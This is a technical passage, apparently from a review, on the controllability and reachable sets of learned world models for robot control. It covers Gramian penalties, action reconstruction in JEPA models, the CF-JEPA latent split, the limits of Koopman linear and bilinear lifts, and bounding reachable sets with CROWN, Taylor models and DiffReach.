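Whether training can exploit this stretching depends on the rest of the loss. The loss that Sharma and colleagues print compares only images, so it doesn't limit the stretching, and the total has no minimum. The full loss that Watter and colleagues use in *Embed to Control* does limit it, because one term pulls the distribution of each latent state towards a Gaussian with mean zero and unit variance. If the scale was optimal before, stretching by c raises that term by (c² - 1)/2 - ln c per latent dimension, while the Gramian term gains 2β ln c. The best choice is then c² = 1 + 2β, which only doubles the eigenvalues at β = 0.5.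 So if Sharma and colleagues kept this term at its usual weight, uniform stretching explains little of the increase, but if they left it out, stretching could explain all of it.

Scale can also affect the MPC objective. The planner minimises the squared latent distance to the goal plus a term that penalises large actions. Stretching the latent space increases the distance term but not the action term, so the planner tends to choose larger actions. Part of the 9% improvement could come from this reweighting. To rule it out, one could retune the weight on the action term in the unpenalised model, or subtract the log-determinant of the latent states' covariance from ln det W, since both change by the same amount under any T. Models such as LeWorldModel mostly avoid the problem because their training pushes the latent states towards a standard Gaussian. If the states matched that distribution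 exactly, T could only be a rotation or reflection, and ln |det T| would be zero.

A second weakness is that the local Gramian treats the Jacobians at one latent state as if they applied everywhere. Passing the rank test at an equilibrium shows that the nonlinear system is controllable in some neighbourhood of it, but not how large that neighbourhood is. We can check this on the pendulum, because its true equations are known. If we advance them in Euler steps of 0.1 seconds, det C is -0.001 at every angle and velocity, so ln det W is about -13.8 everywhere. But the Gramian doesn't account for the motor's torque limit, which is 2. Gravity exerts a torque of 9.8 on a horizontal pendulum, so the motor can't hold the pendulum still at any angle more than about 12 degrees from the vertical.

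The local Gramian can also be singular when the system is controllable. A two-wheeled vehicle can shift sideways by alternately driving and turning, but the Gramian computed from its Jacobians at rest, with both inputs at zero, has rank 2, and the vehicle has three coordinates. The determinant is therefore zero, and the penalty on the true dynamics is infinite. A model can lower this penalty only by incorrectly predicting that the vehicle can slide directly sideways.

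The same pressure can give the model control over quantities that no action affects in the world. Return to the system with A = diag(0.9, 0.8) and B = (1, 0), and fit B with the Gramian term while keeping A at its true value. If the logged inputs have unit variance and are independent of the state, the part of the loss that depends on b₂ is

b₂² - 2β ln |b₂|

Its minimum is at b₂ = √β or -√β, although the true value is zero. At β = 0.005 the model's b₂ is 0.07 in size, and at β = 0.5 it is 0.71. More data do not help, since both terms are averages over the data, and even the sign is arbitrary. At β = 0.5, the sum of squared inputs for moving the second state by 1 drops from 1.8 × 10⁸ in the earlier fit to 362. A planner would consider that affordable, and the second state would still not move. (Sharma and colleagues measure prediction error on images, so their values of β are not comparable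 with these.)

Both test systems are controllable, so the experiments could not reveal this problem. The 2024 version lists uncontrollable dynamics as future work. For now, a large Gramian after such training is evidence about the model's equations, and showing that a given direction is controllable in the world requires a separate test with real actions.

### Making actions recoverable

The Gramian of the latent dynamics also can't show what the encoder has discarded. Suppose one quantity grows by 20% per step and another halves, and the same input is added to both. If the encoder keeps only the second, scaled to unit variance, the next latent state can be predicted perfectly and the one-dimensional latent dynamics pass the rank test. But if the first quantity starts at 1 and the second at 0, the latent state is zero, so a controller has no error to correct while the first quantity grows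 to 38 over 20 steps.

In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove that, for some unstable linear systems, an encoder can minimise a standard training loss while discarding every unstable direction. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), such as LeWorldModel, predicts latent states without reconstructing images. The loss combines the prediction error with SIGReg, the term that makes LeWorldModel's latent states Gaussian. A controller that sees only the latent states can stabilise the system if and only if every direction that does not decay by itself affects those states over time.

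To fix this, they train an additional network to reconstruct the actions taken over H steps from the latent states at the beginning and end. In the linear case, they prove that if the reconstruction is exact, the encoder keeps every direction that the actions can reach within H steps. If the encoder discarded such a direction, two different action sequences from the same start could end in states that differ only along it. The network would then receive the same pair of latent states for both, so it could not reconstruct both sequences correctly.

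The number of steps, H, affects what the encoder must keep. For the cart of the first section, whose input changes its velocity, the change in velocity over one step equals the action, so an encoder that keeps the velocity and discards the position still allows perfect reconstruction for H = 1. For H = 2, a cart that starts at rest at the origin ends at position u(0) with velocity u(0) + u(1), and recovering both inputs requires both the position and the velocity. Exact reconstruction also requires at least as many latent dimensions as action values to recover. It is impossible over long horizons, and Toso and colleagues use the reconstruction term only as a soft penalty.

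Unlike the Gramian penalty, this term depends on what the logged actions did. If an action has no effect, the later latent state contains no information that helps the network reconstruct it. The exception is a log in which a fixed rule chose the actions, because the network can then infer each action from the state before it. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the actions to vary in every direction even when the starting state is fixed, much like the exploration condition in the identifiability theorem.

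Toso and colleagues tested models on balancing a pole on a cart from images and sensor readings, with ten trials per setting. A linear quadratic regulator, which computes a feedback rule from the model's linearisation at the upright position, never succeeded with the SIGReg models and always succeeded with the model trained on action reconstruction. But the cross-entropy planner also succeeded in every trial with the SIGReg models, so their latent states must have contained enough information to balance the pole, and the regulator failed because of the local linearisation. This experiment therefore does not demonstrate the loss of information that the theorem describes as possible. On a simulated two-legged walker, the difference also appeared with a sampling planner, which moved the walker forward by 9.15 metres on average with action reconstruction, by at most 0.66 with SIGReg, and by 14.43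 with the true simulator.

*Bilinear World Models* (Pariente, Boero and colleagues, 2026) designs the network so that actions can be recovered from its latent states. The model predicts the next latent state as Az + M(z)a, where z is the current latent state and a is the action. M(z) is normalised so that its columns stay independent at every z, provided that one learned matrix R remains invertible. A formula then gives the action from two successive latent states. Because the dynamics are simple, a planner can use their derivatives instead of sampling. On four simulated tasks, planning took 0.7 to 3.1 seconds per episode instead of minutes. Success rates ranged from 75% to 100%, matching or exceeding those of LeWorldModel and a second rival.

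Independent columns guarantee that two different actions never produce the same next latent state, but not that the agent can reach every latent state. For example, the system with A = diag(0.9, 0.8) and B = (1, 0) meets the condition but is uncontrollable. The structure also gives every action some effect in the latent space, even a command to an unplugged motor. Pariente and colleagues assume in their theorem that every action direction has an independent effect in the real system at every state.

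### Separating what the agent controls from what it does not

Much of what a camera records, such as background traffic, moves regardless of what the agent does. No training term should make this motion look controllable. It can also mask the effects of actions. *Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in scenes with such motion, a world model's predictions for different actions can become indistinguishable while its training loss keeps improving. The reachable set of such a model shrinks towards a single trajectory. The paper proposes predicting the next latent state for many actions and subtracting the average from each prediction, which cancels whatever the predictions have in common. This works on an already trained model, but it fails for distractors whose motion correlates with the action. It also removes effects such as gravity, which no action changes but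 a planner must account for.

Another approach divides the latent state during training. Iso-Dream had separate branches for controllable and uncontrollable dynamics. The later *CausalDreamer* (2026) sorts the latent state of a pretrained image tokenizer into four categories and feeds the action only to the controllable ones.

The most detailed recent test of such a split comes from Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, where CF stands for "controllability factorized". They assume that the world consists of a part that actions influence and a part that evolves by itself, with no influence between the two. The encoder outputs 192 numbers. The first 128 form the controllable part, z_c, and the other 64 the uncontrollable part, z_u. Four losses shape them:

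- The forward loss compares predicted and actual latent states. The predictor for z_c receives the action, and the predictor for z_u does not.
- The inverse loss trains a network to recover the action from two successive values of z_c.
- The adversarial loss trains another network to recover the action from z_u, while the encoder learns to make this as hard as possible.
- SIGReg spreads out the latent states, as in LeWorldModel.

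The planner then measures its distance to the goal in z_c alone.

Byrd and colleagues compare their model with LeWorldModel and with the Sensorimotor World Model (SMWM), which replaces SIGReg with an inverse loss on the whole latent state. They added distractors in both training and testing, using coloured rectangles that slide along the edges of the image without covering the task. The success rates are below, and the results without distractors for LeWorldModel and SMWM come from the papers that introduced them.

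| Task | Rectangles | LeWorldModel | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (two-link arm) | 0 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| | 2 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| PushT (pushing a block) | 0 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| | 2 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | 64 | not reported | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 0 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| | 2 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| | 32 | not reported | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Cube (robot gripper) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
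| | 2 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| | 128 | not reported | 0.73 | 0.70 |

With only two rectangles in the scene, LeWorldModel failed on Reacher and PushT. SMWM matched CF-JEPA on three of the four tasks at that level of clutter, so recovering actions already provides much of the protection. CF-JEPA did better than SMWM on Reacher, where the thin arm fills little of the image, and in heavy clutter. In clean scenes, however, CF-JEPA trailed LeWorldModel by 0.25 on Reacher and 0.18 on PushT.

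The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the split, because CF-JEPA also combines SIGReg with an inverse loss, while LeWorldModel uses only SIGReg and SMWM uses only an inverse loss. Training a model with both losses but an undivided latent state would show how much the split contributes. On Reacher, there is some direct evidence that the split works as intended. A decoder trained afterwards could reconstruct the arm from z_c but produced only a blur from z_u. With the other two models, the arm was missing entirely from the reconstructions. When the rectangles appeared, the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the latent states effectively occupy, fell from 48.2 to 2.2 in LeWorldModel, from 3.7 to 1.0 in SMWM, and from 42.3 to 12.9 in CF-JEPA.

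The Cube task is a weak test of perception. The agent commands the gripper's position directly, and Byrd and colleagues found that success did not change when they covered the whole scene or turned the camera away from the robot. They therefore added a task in which the agent controls the joints of an arm and must infer their angles from the image. With 16 rectangles and a tolerance of 6 centimetres, CF-JEPA succeeded in 83% of trials and SMWM in 79%. At 2 centimetres the figures were 35% and 22%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points for CF-JEPA across three training runs.

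On PushT, CF-JEPA did better with two rectangles than without any. Byrd and colleagues suspect that SIGReg forces the model to put information in z_u, and that useful information ends up there because a clean PushT scene contains nothing uncontrollable. In line with this, the block's position and angle were easier to read from z_c when the model had trained with rectangles. The inverse loss may contribute, because it covers a single step. The pusher's movement is usually enough to identify the action, so this loss gives the encoder little reason to keep the block in z_c, even though the task is to move the block. Reconstructing actions over several steps, as Toso and colleagues do, would not necessarily solve this, since the pusher's path may still be enough to identify the actions.

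The assumption that the two parts never interact is harder to fix. Byrd and colleagues say their model does not cover a person working next to the robot. The robot's actions don't determine where the person walks, so a correct split would put the person in z_u. The planner uses only z_c, so it would treat a path through the person as free.

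## Linear latent models, and what their controllability says about the real system

A developer can look for a latent space in which the dynamics are linear. The Kalman test then gives one answer for the whole model, not only for the neighbourhood of one latent state, and the Gramian is the same everywhere. MPC with a quadratic objective also becomes a convex problem, which a computer can solve quickly without getting stuck in a poor local solution. Whether the result of the Kalman test also holds for the real system depends on how the latent states relate to the real ones.

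### Lifting a nonlinear system

The approach goes back to Bernard Koopman, who in 1931 studied how functions of a system's state evolve instead of the state itself. If a system without inputs moves from x to f(x), then the value of a function ψ changes from ψ(x) to ψ(f(x)). Replacing ψ(x) with ψ(f(x)) is linear in ψ even when f is not linear, because the future value of a sum of two functions is the sum of their future values. There are infinitely many such functions, but a usable linear model needs a lift, which is a finite list of functions whose rates of change are weighted sums of functions in the same list.

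Bartzioka and Khosravi (2026), in *Learning Control-Relevant Koopman Representations from Input-Output Trajectories*, use a system for which a finite lift exists:

ẋ₁ = μx₁
ẋ₂ = λ(x₂ - x₁²) + u

The only nonlinear term is x₁². Taking it as a third coordinate gives the lift z = Ψ(x) = (x₁, x₂, x₁²). Since x₁² changes at the rate 2x₁ẋ₁ = 2μx₁², the lifted state follows

ż₁ = μz₁
ż₂ = λz₂ - λz₃ + u
ż₃ = 2μz₃

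This has the form ż = Az + Bu and reproduces the original motion exactly for any input. When the equations are unknown, engineers choose a list of functions or train an encoder to produce one, then fit A and B to data. The result is a world model with linear latent dynamics.

For a system ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, an exact lift must meet two conditions. If J(x) is the Jacobian of Ψ, the chain rule gives ż = J(x)f(x) + J(x)g(x)u. This equals AΨ(x) + Bu for all inputs only if, at every x,

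J(x)f(x) = AΨ(x)
J(x)g(x) = B

The first condition concerns the motion when the input is zero. The second requires the input to push the lifted state in the same direction and at the same rate wherever the system is. The example meets the second condition because the input never affects x₁, the variable that the lift squares.

In *Differential Geometric Conditions for Koopman Linearizability of Control-Affine Systems*, Deka (2026) takes the same system with μ = λ = 1 and moves the input to the first equation. Then x₁² changes at the rate 2x₁² + 2x₁u, so the input's effect on x₁² depends on x₁, which violates the second condition. Deka proves that no other finite lift that retains the whole state gives an exact linear model near the origin. The original and modified systems behave identically when u = 0, so one cannot tell from recordings made without inputs whether an exact linear model exists.

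### Why a longer lift always fails the Kalman test

Bartzioka and Khosravi prove that an exact lift with N coordinates is never fully controllable if N is larger than n, the number of real state variables. The proof uses Lie brackets. The rate of change of Ψ along a vector field v is Jv. For an exact lift, this rate is the constant B along g and AΨ along f. Now differentiate each of these along the other field. Along g, AΨ changes at the rate AJg = AB. Along f, B does not change at all. The difference between the two orders of differentiation is the rate of change of Ψ along the Lie bracket of f and g, so AB equals J(x) times that bracket, up to sign. Repeating the step with the bracket in place of g gives A²B, then A³B, and so on. Every column of the lifted Kalman matrix

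C = [B, AB, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B]

is therefore J(x) times some vector. Since J(x) has only n columns,

rank C ≤ rank J(x) ≤ n < N

Deka gives a geometric reason for the same result. An exact model that starts from the lifted image of a real state can only reach the images of other real states. These images form an n-dimensional surface, which cannot fill an N-dimensional space.

In the example, B = (0, 1, 0), AB = (0, λ, 0) and A²B = (0, λ², 0), so the rank is 1 out of 3. Even without knowing A, we can show that the rank is at most 1. The columns of C must lie in the span of the columns of J(x), which are (1, 0, 2x₁) and (0, 1, 0), for every value of x₁, and only multiples of (0, 1, 0) do. Geometrically, the surface of real states, z₃ = z₁², is curved along z₁ and straight along z₂, and the input can move the state only along z₂. The same argument shows that the rank of an exact lift reaches n only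 if the surface is flat, in which case the additional coordinates are just linear combinations of the original ones plus constants.

Two of the three directions fail in this example. The first fails because the input has no effect on x₁ in the real system, and the third because x₁ already determines that coordinate. A lifted model can fail the test even when the real system is controllable. Shang, Haseli and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* that a linear system with a constant term, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + r, becomes linear under the lift (x, 1). No input can change the 1, so the lifted model always fails, even if inputs can drive x anywhere. To learn about the real system, an engineer has to test whether inputs can reach the images of real states, rather than every point in the latent space.

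Because of the rank bound, the controllability Gramian of an exact longer lift has determinant zero, so the log-determinant term that Sharma and colleagues add to the training loss would push a model away from an exact lift. For this reason, Bartzioka and Khosravi choose not to train on this quantity.

Some developers build controllability into the latent model anyway. *Latent Linear Quadratic Regulator for Robotic Control Tasks* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a latent state with more coordinates than the robot's state and fixes A and B in advance. Each input feeds a chain of latent coordinates, each of which passes its value to the next, so the latent model satisfies the Kalman test whatever the encoder learns. If the lift is smooth, Deka's geometric argument still applies even though the model advances in discrete steps, so the model cannot be exact. Its controllability is a design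 choice and provides no evidence about the robot.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also trained models with freely learned A and B on simulated tasks with a Panda robot arm, and the Kalman matrices of these models lost rank. They suggest that approximation errors caused this. The rank bound offers another explanation, since a longer lift has to lose rank as it approaches exactness. An inexact model can still be useful. Near the arm's equilibrium, the model with fixed matrices matched the linearised closed-loop motion best. The method also computes actions up to twenty times faster than the optimiser it replaces.

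### Latent states that match no real state

The system ẋ = u has one state variable and can reach every value of x. Under the lift z = (x, x²), the second coordinate changes at the rate 2xu, so no constant B is exact. Suppose the logged values of x are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the inputs are random, average zero and do not depend on x. With unlimited data, least squares returns A = 0 and B = (1, 2), where the 2 is the average of 2x. In this model, the states reachable from the origin form the line z₂ = 2z₁. The real system's lifted states lie on the parabola z₂ = z₁², which meets the line only at x = 0 and x = 2.

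With a finite log, the entries of A will differ slightly from zero. If the lower-left entry comes out as 0.01, then AB = (0, 0.01), the rank rises to 2, and the model passes the Kalman test. Its reachable set is then the whole plane, including (1, -1), a position of 1 whose square is -1. A planner that minimises z₂ to bring x to zero may aim for such points. So if a lift has more coordinates than the real state, passing the test proves that the model is not exact.

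An exact model can also produce impossible states if it starts from one. Shang and colleagues illustrate this with the system x₁(t+1) = x₁ + x₂² + u, x₂(t+1) = 0.9x₂, which the lift (x₁, x₂, x₂²) makes linear. At each step, the model adds the third coordinate to x₁, then multiplies that coordinate by 0.81. Suppose x₂ is zero but the encoder sets the third coordinate to 0.1. With no input, the real x₁ stays constant, but the model's x₁ drifts by a total of 0.1 / (1 - 0.81), or about 0.53.

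A trained encoder may also give a single real state several latent states. Bartzioka and Khosravi tested this on their first example, with μ = -0.05 and λ = -1. The encoder computed three latent coordinates from only the last five seconds of inputs and of the output x₁ + x₂. When it was trained on noise-free data, starting from the result of a standard linear identification method, it recovered the known lift, up to a linear change of coordinates, with a relative error below 0.0004. The second singular value of the Kalman matrix was less than 10⁻⁵ times the first, so the matrix effectively had rank 1, as the theory requires.

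When training started from random weights, the model still predicted outputs well, with an error of 0.016. But it mapped two histories that ended in the same real state to latent states about 1.3 apart, in coordinates scaled by their covariance. Nearly all of this difference lay in a direction that hardly affects the output, so the prediction error did not reveal it. A planner that measures latent distance to a goal could find a gap of that size even after the system had reached the goal.

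### Which systems have an exact linear model

Any linear model predicts the state after k steps as a function of the starting state plus a fixed weighted sum of the inputs. If the model is exact, the real system must have this form for every k. The system x(t+1) = x(t)² + u(t) has it for one step, but its state after two steps contains u(0)², so it has no exact linear model.

From this observation Shang and colleagues derive a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. They assume that the states form an open convex set, that the inputs form an open set, that every state has a predecessor, and that the real state is a linear function of the lifted one. An exact linear model then exists if and only if a linear change of coordinates splits the state into two parts, p and q, with

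p(t+1) = Fp(t) + G(q(t)) + Du(t)
q(t+1) = h(q(t))

where F and D are constant matrices. They call this the control-affine preserved structure. All nonlinearity comes from q, which evolves by itself, and the inputs act on p exactly as they would in a linear system. The exact model may need infinitely many coordinates. A finite one exists if and only if some finite list of functions of q evolves linearly and yields both q and G(q) as weighted sums. In the system with x₂(t+1) = 0.9x₂, p is x₁ and q is x₂, and the list is (x₂, x₂²).

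Under this theorem's assumptions, no system that is both nonlinear and controllable has an exact linear model. If the part q is present, no input affects it, so the real system is not controllable. If q is absent, G is a constant and the real system is already linear, apart from a constant term.

Allowing the real state to be a nonlinear function of the lifted one admits a few more systems. For x > 0, the system ẋ = xu becomes ż = u under z = ln x, and the Kalman test on z correctly shows that the system is controllable. Deka characterises these cases in continuous time for lifts with exactly n coordinates. The repeated brackets of f with the input fields must span all n directions, and the bracket of any two of these repeated brackets must be zero. Such systems are linear systems written in nonlinear coordinates. Many controllable systems fail the second requirement, including Deka's example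 ẋ₁ = x₁² + x₂, ẋ₂ = u.

Adding more functions to the lift does not remove the problem. For a system without inputs, the prediction error over a finite horizon can approach zero as the numbers of functions and data points grow, under suitable conditions. Shang and colleagues prove that this fails for a controlled system without an exact linear model. The state predicted by a linear model is linear in the inputs apart from a constant. A limit of such functions has the same form, so linear models can approximate a system arbitrarily well only if its state has that form too. An imperfect linear model may still be good enough for feedback control, which keeps correcting for the model's errors. Shang and colleagues also give a symbolic procedure for checking whether a system has the required structure, but it requires the system's equations, which the developer of a world model usually lacks.

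### Bilinear models

The system ẋ = u with the lift (x, x²) has an exact model after all if the model may contain products of inputs and latent coordinates, because ż₂ = 2z₁u. A model of this kind is called bilinear:

ż = Az + Bu + u₁N₁z + … + uₘNₘz

where N₁ to Nₘ are constant matrices. Bilinear models suit systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, because any function ψ of the state then changes at a rate that has one part due to f and another, multiplied by u, due to g. Both parts are linear in ψ. Zhang and Li (2022), in *Koopman Bilinearization of Nonlinear Control Systems*, use this to show that every such system with smooth equations has an exact bilinear form, and they extend the bracket test to it. In general, though, this form has infinitely many coordinates, so a finite bilinear model is usually an approximation too.

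Where a bilinear model is exact, it preserves the real system's reachable set. In the parabola example, z₂ - z₁² changes at the rate 2z₁u - 2z₁u = 0, so a prediction that starts on the parabola stays on it, and the set reachable from the origin is the entire parabola. The bilinear model is not controllable in the plane, although the real system is controllable.

Sinha, Nandanoori and colleagues (2022) prove in *Data-driven Stabilization of Discrete-time Control-affine Nonlinear Systems* that if the lifted bilinear model is controllable, so is the original system. Their lift gives different real states different images, so if no input leads from one real state to another, none leads between their images. The parabola example shows that the converse is false. If an exact smooth lift has more coordinates than the real state, the lifted model is never controllable, because its predictions cannot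 leave the surface of real states. If the model only has to reach points on that surface, it is controllable exactly when the original system is. But checking this requires a description of the surface, which a trained encoder does not provide.

Spanning brackets don't guarantee controllability for bilinear models, just as they don't for other nonlinear systems. In the first section's example, ẋ₁ = u, ẋ₂ = x₁², the brackets span the plane, but x₂ can never fall. Adding the coordinate z₃ = x₁² makes the system bilinear: ż₁ = u, ż₂ = z₃, ż₃ = 2z₁u. If a fitting error lets z₃ drop below zero, x₂ falls in the model, and the model can reach states that the real system can't. Sinha and colleagues state that spanning brackets are enough for controllability, but this system is a counterexample.

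In discrete time, even the parabola example is no longer exactly bilinear, because when x becomes x + u, x² becomes x² + 2xu + u². Sinha and colleagues keep only the terms linear in u. Dropping u² here causes an error of 0.01 when u = 0.1 and 1 when u = 1. *Gramians for a New Class of Nonlinear Control Systems Using Koopman* (2025) instead defines a new input v(x, u) that contains all the state-dependent effects and acts through a constant B. For the parabola, v would be (u, 2xu). An analysis that treated the two components of v as independent would again find the whole plane reachable, although at any given x the first determines the second.

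Bilinear models are also harder to control. Their predictions contain products of inputs at different steps, so MPC is generally no longer a convex problem. For a controllable linear model with unlimited inputs, a linear feedback rule can stabilise the origin from every starting state. For bilinear models, Sinha and colleagues solve a matrix inequality to find a feedback rule and an ellipsoid around the origin, and the rule is guaranteed to stabilise the model only from starting states inside that ellipsoid.

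### A better Gramian without better control

The Duffing oscillator is a standard test system in which a spring pushes a mass away from the centre when it is close and back when it is far. Bartzioka and Khosravi simulated the version

ẋ₁ = x₂
ẋ₂ = -0.5x₂ + x₁ - 4x₁³ + 0.5u

The mass can rest stably at x₁ = 0.5 and x₁ = -0.5, and unstably at 0. No useful exact linear lift exists, however many coordinates it has. The condition Jg = B means the lift must have the form Ψ(x) = Γ(x₁) + bx₂ with b constant. Substituting this into Jf = AΨ and comparing the terms that contain x₂ shows that Γ is a straight-line function of x₁. The remaining terms require AΓ(x₁) = b(x₁ - 4x₁³). The left side is a straight-line function of x₁ and the right side is a cubic, so they can be equal only if b is zero, which makes Ψ constant.

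They therefore trained approximate linear models with six latent coordinates, using half-second windows of inputs and noisy positions. Because the controllability Gramian was unsuitable for training, they used its counterpart, the observability Gramian, whose eigenvalues measure how strongly differences between latent states affect the output. A second training stage increased the determinant of this Gramian while keeping the prediction and consistency errors within about 10% of their earlier values. They normalised the latent states by their covariance so that the model could not increase the determinant merely by rescaling its latent space.

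The controllers then had to move the mass to 0.5, -0.5, 0 and 0.25, with five seconds for each target and inputs limited to between -1 and 1. A trial failed if the average error over the last second at any target exceeded 0.1. The "observer" carries the latent state forward with the model and corrects it after each measurement, while "re-encoding" recomputes it from the latest window. The last column shows the number of trials in which, according to the model, holding at least one target would take an input beyond the limit.

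| Model | Latent state from | Error in last second | Failed trials | Trials with an infeasible target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Gramian stage | observer | 0.030 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| After Gramian stage | observer | 0.034 | 0 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Before Gramian stage | re-encoding | 0.010 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| After Gramian stage | re-encoding | 0.011 | 0 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| 51 fixed functions | observer | 0.061 | 29 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
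| 51 fixed functions | re-encoding | 0.023 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Linearisation at x₁ = 0 | Kalman filter | 0.112 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| True equations | extended Kalman filter | 0.009 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The Gramian stage raised the logarithm of the Gramian's determinant from -42.2 to -33.3 on average, but tracking did not improve. In one of the five training runs, the stage found no acceptable improvement and kept the original model, and in the other four, the tracking error with the observer rose. These increases are small compared with the variation between runs, so they are stronger evidence that the stage did not help than that it did harm. Much of the Gramian's apparent gain also depended on the normalisation. In coordinates with exactly unit covariance, the logarithm rose by only 1.0 to 2.8 in the four runs where the model changed, instead of 6.3 to 14.0.

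Re-encoding had a much larger effect, cutting the error of the original models by two thirds. The Gramian describes how well the outputs reveal the initial latent state if the model is correct, so it does not account for the model's errors, which disturb the observer at every step.

The infeasible targets all came from a single training run. Holding the real mass at position r takes an input of 8r³ - 2r, which is zero at 0.5 and -0.5. A linear model cannot match this curve because its input must be proportional to r. After the Gramian stage, one model required an input of magnitude about 1.38 to hold either position, which is beyond the limit. The controller still succeeded because it used the computed input only as a reference in its objective and replanned after every measurement. An engineer using the same model to list the positions the mass can hold would have ruled out 0.5 and -0.5,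 where the mass stays without any input.

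## Computing a bound on the states a learned model can reach

Where no linear model is accurate enough, an engineer can keep the nonlinear network and bound its reachable set directly. The computation starts from a set of states, bounds the network's outputs for every state in that set, and repeats this for each further step. The result is an over-approximation, which includes every state the model can reach and possibly some it cannot. If it contains no harmful state, the model cannot reach one, but finding a harmful state in it does not show that the model can reach that state.

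The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) also describes the reverse procedure, which starts from the unsafe states and bounds the set of states that can lead to them. According to the survey, early tools for systems with neural controllers often produced bounds much larger than the true set. A two-neuron network is enough to show how this happens.

### Why intervals grow

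Let the latent dynamics be

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) - ReLU(x)

where ReLU(y) equals y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. For x between -1 and 0, f(x) equals x + 1. Above that range it equals 1, and below it 0. If the starting state lies somewhere in [-1, 1], the state after one step lies in [0, 1]. After two steps it is exactly 1, and it stays there.

Interval arithmetic replaces every number in the calculation with a lower and an upper limit. For x in [-1, 1], the first neuron outputs something in [0, 2] and the second something in [0, 1]. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives [-1, 2]. The lower end would need the first neuron at 0 and the second at 1, which never happens, because the first is 0 only at x = -1 and the second is then 0 too. Interval arithmetic has lost the fact that both neurons receive the same x. The next step starts from the wider interval, so the excess grows:

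| Step | True set | Interval arithmetic | Width | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [-1, 1] | [-1, 1] | 2 | [-1, 1] |
| 1 | [0, 1] | [-1, 2] | 3 | [0, 1.5] |
| 2 | 1 | [-2, 3] | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | [-3, 4] | 7 | 1 |

After ten steps the interval has a width of 21, and the true set is still a single point.

### Linear bounds and Taylor models

The last column comes from CROWN, a 2018 method that bounds a network's output by linear functions of its input instead of by constants. It works backward from the output and bounds each ReLU above and below by straight lines. If a neuron's input cannot change sign, the ReLU is already linear, so both bounds equal it. If the input y ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the ReLU lies below the line u(y - l)/(u - l) and above any line αy with α between 0 and 1.

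In the first step, x + 1 is never negative, so the first neuron outputs exactly x + 1. The second neuron's output lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2 if we choose α = 1/2. Since f subtracts it, the upper line gives the lower bound and the lower line gives the upper bound:

x/2 + 1/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ x/2 + 1

Over [-1, 1] this gives [0, 1.5]. With α = 1 the result would be the exact set, [0, 1]. In the second step neither neuron has a negative input, so f(x) = (x + 1) - x = 1. In a large network, many neurons have inputs that can change sign, and each of them loosens the bound somewhat.

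With several state variables, a box also loses the relations between them. Suppose the dynamics rotate a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at every step, and the starting states fill an upright square. The smallest upright square around the rotated one is √2 times as wide. If an algorithm draws a new box at each step, the box is 16 times as wide after eight steps, although the true square is back where it began. Better optimisation within each step does not help, because each box is already the smallest that contains the rotated previous box. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses mixed-integer programming to find the limits of each coordinate, and notes that repeating this step after step can still give a coarse result. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes a remedy called one-shot reachability, which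 bounds all the steps in a single calculation, but that calculation has to handle one copy of the network for each step.

A Taylor model is another remedy. It describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for whatever the polynomial misses. The simplest version is linear:

x = c + Az + r

Each entry of z lies between -1 and 1 and represents the unknown position within the starting box. The term r lies in a small interval. A rotation acts on c, A and r. If r is zero at the start, eight rotations bring A back to its original value and the set does not grow. In the ReLU example, the Taylor model after one step is 0.75 + 0.5z, plus or minus 0.25.

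### How DiffReach computes its sets

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, combine the two methods in a tool called DiffReach. For a neural model that advances in discrete steps, it works as follows:

1. It writes the box of possible starting states as c + Az.
2. At each step it substitutes c + Az + r for the network's input and treats z and r as the unknowns.
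3. It runs CROWN with the restriction that the lower and upper bounds have the same slope, as they do in the example above. The next state then lies between two parallel linear functions, which is again a linear Taylor model.
4. It reads off a box for checking against obstacles, but carries the Taylor model forward to the next step.

Earlier tools also combined Taylor models with CROWN, but Shen and Chou say these tools typically converted the set to intervals when passing it between the two, which discarded the dependence.

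For motion in continuous time, DiffReach must bound the solution of a differential equation. It guesses a polynomial for the motion over a short time, adds an interval for the error, and substitutes both into the equation's integral form. If the result lies inside the guess, the guess contains the true solution. For example, for ẋ = -x over 0.1 seconds with a starting value x₀ between -1 and 1, substituting the guess x₀(1 - t) with an error of up to 0.01 gives the same polynomial with an error of at most 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.006. Since 0.006 is less than 0.01, the guess contains the true solution, and repeating the substitution tightens the interval. If the new error had been larger than 0.01, DiffReach would have widened the interval and tried again. With a neural controller, DiffReach first bounds the controller's output with CROWN, then holds that output constant while it bounds the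 motion until the next control update.

The polynomials in DiffReach are linear or nearly so, which makes them less precise than those of older tools. In exchange, every set with n state variables fits in an array of the same size, about n² numbers, and a graphics processor can handle many sets at once. The whole calculation is also differentiable, so training can adjust a network's weights, and a planner can adjust its actions, to make the set smaller.

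### Training for small reachable sets

Shen and Chou use this in what they call certified training. For each training episode they start from a small box around the recorded state, apply the recorded actions, and add up the widths of the resulting boxes over all steps and coordinates. Calling the sum V, training minimises

prediction loss + λ × (average of ln(1 + V))

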